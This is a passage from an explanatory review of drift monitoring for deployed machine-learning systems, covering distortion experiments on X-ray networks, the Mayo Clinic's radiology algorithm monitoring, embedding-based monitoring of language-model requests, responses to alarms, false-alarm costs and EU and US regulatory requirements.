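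Such pure cases are artificial, but ordinary image changes come fairly close. Badea and colleagues applied 30 distortions, such as blur, noise and rotation. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the features had no effect on the five outputs. The feature detector raised an alarm for 97% of the distortions, and the output detector for 52%.

They then tested whether the size of a shift could predict the rise in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The change in the average predicted probabilities predicted it best, with an error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for guessing the average rise from other distortions. The feature measures did no better than that guess. For losses in AUC, the order reversed, and MMD on the features predicted best. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of performance loss matters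 before choosing what to monitor.

Badea and colleagues kept both networks, although each had an AUC below the minimum of 0.75 they had set in advance. Two other networks passed that threshold and gave the same result for changes that do not affect the outputs.

### Live monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe 17 radiology algorithms in use at the Mayo Clinic, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team began monitoring them systematically in 2024. It tracks how often each algorithm runs and fails, and compares patient ages, scanner settings and similar data with earlier values. It uses simple methods, including control charts, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests and alerts for any new scanner model.

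The clearest successes came from counting how often each algorithm ran, which showed that two had dropped to zero runs a week. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. Staff ran the algorithm on request until they had corrected the routing rules. In the other, changes to the computer system had cut the algorithm off, and the team retired it because a replacement was already in use. A drift detector that compares images would have had no images to test in either case.

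A third problem did involve input shift. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on images from new photon-counting CT scanners. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% and hid the increase. During the annual review, the team traced the failures to very large images and thin slices, and changed the rules to exclude such scans while it developed a new model. The failures had slowed specialists, who took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the algorithm's output and 19 minutes with it.

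These examples are good evidence for monitoring the whole system, but they concern missing outputs more than wrong ones. To catch wrong outputs, the team relies on people who review results and report errors. For three algorithms, the corrections staff make during normal work also provide true labels.

### Other deployed systems and surveys of practice

Some deployed models deteriorate slowly. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a risk score used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration. According to the paper, drift may be greater in hospitals with more varied patients or faster-changing practices. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a systematic review, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUC stayed around 0.70 (range 0.66 to 0.74) during 19 weeks of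 use.

The same review cites a national survey in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and says most of these lacked continuous drift detection. The review also calls 47.4% a majority, so its account of the survey needs some caution. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, say radiology AI often goes unmonitored. They propose checking a commercial product's predictions against a group of other models, which a hospital can do without access to the product's internals.

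Outside medicine, most measured results come from trials on company data, such as the profiling of hosts on networks that F-Secure monitors and the tests of CDSeer at Ericsson. These trials use realistic data, but they don't show how a detector performs in routine use.

None of the systems covered here has a documented production use of a GAN or density-based drift detector. The Mayo Clinic uses neither, and ODIN and the mobile-network GAN were tested on recorded or testbed data. Some organisations may use such detectors without publishing the results. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, notes that few reports describe any monitoring in operation.

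### Monitoring text through embeddings

A language-model service can monitor users' requests much as a hospital monitors images. An embedding model turns each request into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. The operator saves the embeddings from a normal period and compares new ones with them, using MMD, a classifier two-sample test or the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets.

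Suppose every embedding has length 1, and the average of all the embeddings has length 0.7. Two windows of 1,000 requests will then typically have averages about 0.03 apart even without drift. If 5% of requests move to a new topic whose average embedding is 0.6 away from the old average, the true average moves by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the measured distance between windows typically rises to about 0.04. These distances are hard to interpret on their own, so the threshold should come from many comparisons between windows without drift.

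The operator can find out what has changed by reading the requests that a classifier most confidently identifies as new. Clustering recent requests can also reveal a new topic, such as complaints about a failed payment system.

A shift in the embeddings does not directly measure the quality of the answers. If a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, customers may keep asking the same questions, so the embeddings stay the same even if the assistant still gives the old period. Before a holiday, questions about delivery may become much more common and set off an alarm even though the assistant answers them well.

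Embeddings can also miss small differences that matter. "Can I cancel after 14 days?" and "Can I cancel after 40 days?" probably have very similar embeddings but may need opposite answers. Updating the embedding model can also change every embedding, so the operator has to recompute the reference data with the new version.

To measure quality, someone has to check a sample of answers. The language-model test of prediction-powered risk monitoring included such a check, but it was a controlled experiment and did not use data from a working service.

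### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to check the data pipeline, since this is quick and pipeline faults can look like drift. The operator can look for a drop in the number of inputs, missing fields, different units, and changes to software or equipment. If a fault explains the alarm, retraining would be a mistake, because the new model would learn from corrupted data.

If the pipeline works, the operator can next locate the affected group by repeating the comparison for each hospital, scanner, age group and predicted label. In the Toronto study, the overall figures would have hidden much of the loss for respiratory patients. With so many tests, a difference in one small group is a reason to investigate further but does not yet prove harm.

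The operator then needs true labels for a sample of recent inputs. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that clear normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. If they read 300 and find no missed disease, the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate among cleared X-rays is below about 1%, because at a 1% miss rate the chance of finding no misses in 300 X-rays is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

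The sample used to measure a model's accuracy has to match the current inputs. Kore and colleagues warn that a fixed sampling plan can hide a loss of accuracy after the population changes. For example, if a model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, its overall error rate is 11% when 90% of patients are men. If the population changes to 90% women, the true rate rises to 19%, but a sample that is still 90% men will give 11%.

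If the sample confirms harm, the operator can choose among the responses listed in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*: review, recalibration, retraining, restriction or withdrawal, depending on the risk. Recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities without retraining it, and is enough if the model still ranks cases correctly. Retraining needs enough labels from the new conditions. Subasri and colleagues found that training too long on recent data made the model forget earlier patterns.

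Restricting a model's use is often the fastest safe response when only one group is affected. The Mayo Clinic, for example, stopped sending large CT images to the artery algorithm but kept using it for other scans. Withdrawing the model makes more sense when the harm is widespread or nobody can determine which cases are safe.

### The costs of computing and false alarms

A drift test can take very little time to compute if the network's outputs are already available. For a window of 200 X-rays, Badea and colleagues measured 0.02 milliseconds for comparing average outputs and 6 milliseconds for the slowest method, which used an error estimator, excluding the time to run the X-ray network. Methods that train on each new batch need more computation. Koch and colleagues had to shrink their images from 512 to 96 pixels a side because the kernel test needed too much memory.

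False alarms are likely to be a much greater burden because people have to investigate them. When Badea and colleagues tested the detectors on unchanged images, they raised an alarm in one or two of every 30 windows, roughly as expected at the 5% level. None of these hospital studies measures the staff time spent on false alarms, but we can estimate it roughly. Checking for a rise in error from 10% to 15% requires 253 images. If a daily test raises 18 false alarms a year and staff spend five minutes on each image, they would spend about 380 hours a year investigating false alarms.

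### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The main official texts on monitoring in the EU and the United States do not prescribe a drift detection method. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life, but lets them choose the statistical test.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, made the rules on this monitoring plan more flexible. The Council of the EU says the proposal aimed to stop prescribing a harmonised plan. The European Commission must now publish guidance on the plan instead, according to a timeline by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026).

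The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. Digital Policy Alert, a regulatory tracker, says that the monitoring and incident-reporting duties began to apply to some Annex I products on 2 August 2026. These accounts conflict, so providers of such products should check the amended law.

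Medical AI in the EU also falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which already requires manufacturers to monitor products in use. Koch and colleagues explain that a manufacturer that detects a shift should investigate the cause, reassess the product's benefits and risks, and document the result. They stress that not every shift requires a correction. If the product does need corrective action, the manufacturer must also inform the authorities.

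The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans for AI devices, in which a manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time. Automatic retraining after an alarm may need fresh authorisation if the resulting update falls outside the plan. The plans govern changes to the device and do not require any particular drift detector.

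*Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses workshops and a literature review to identify gaps and open questions, but does not set requirements. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on which monitoring methods to use.
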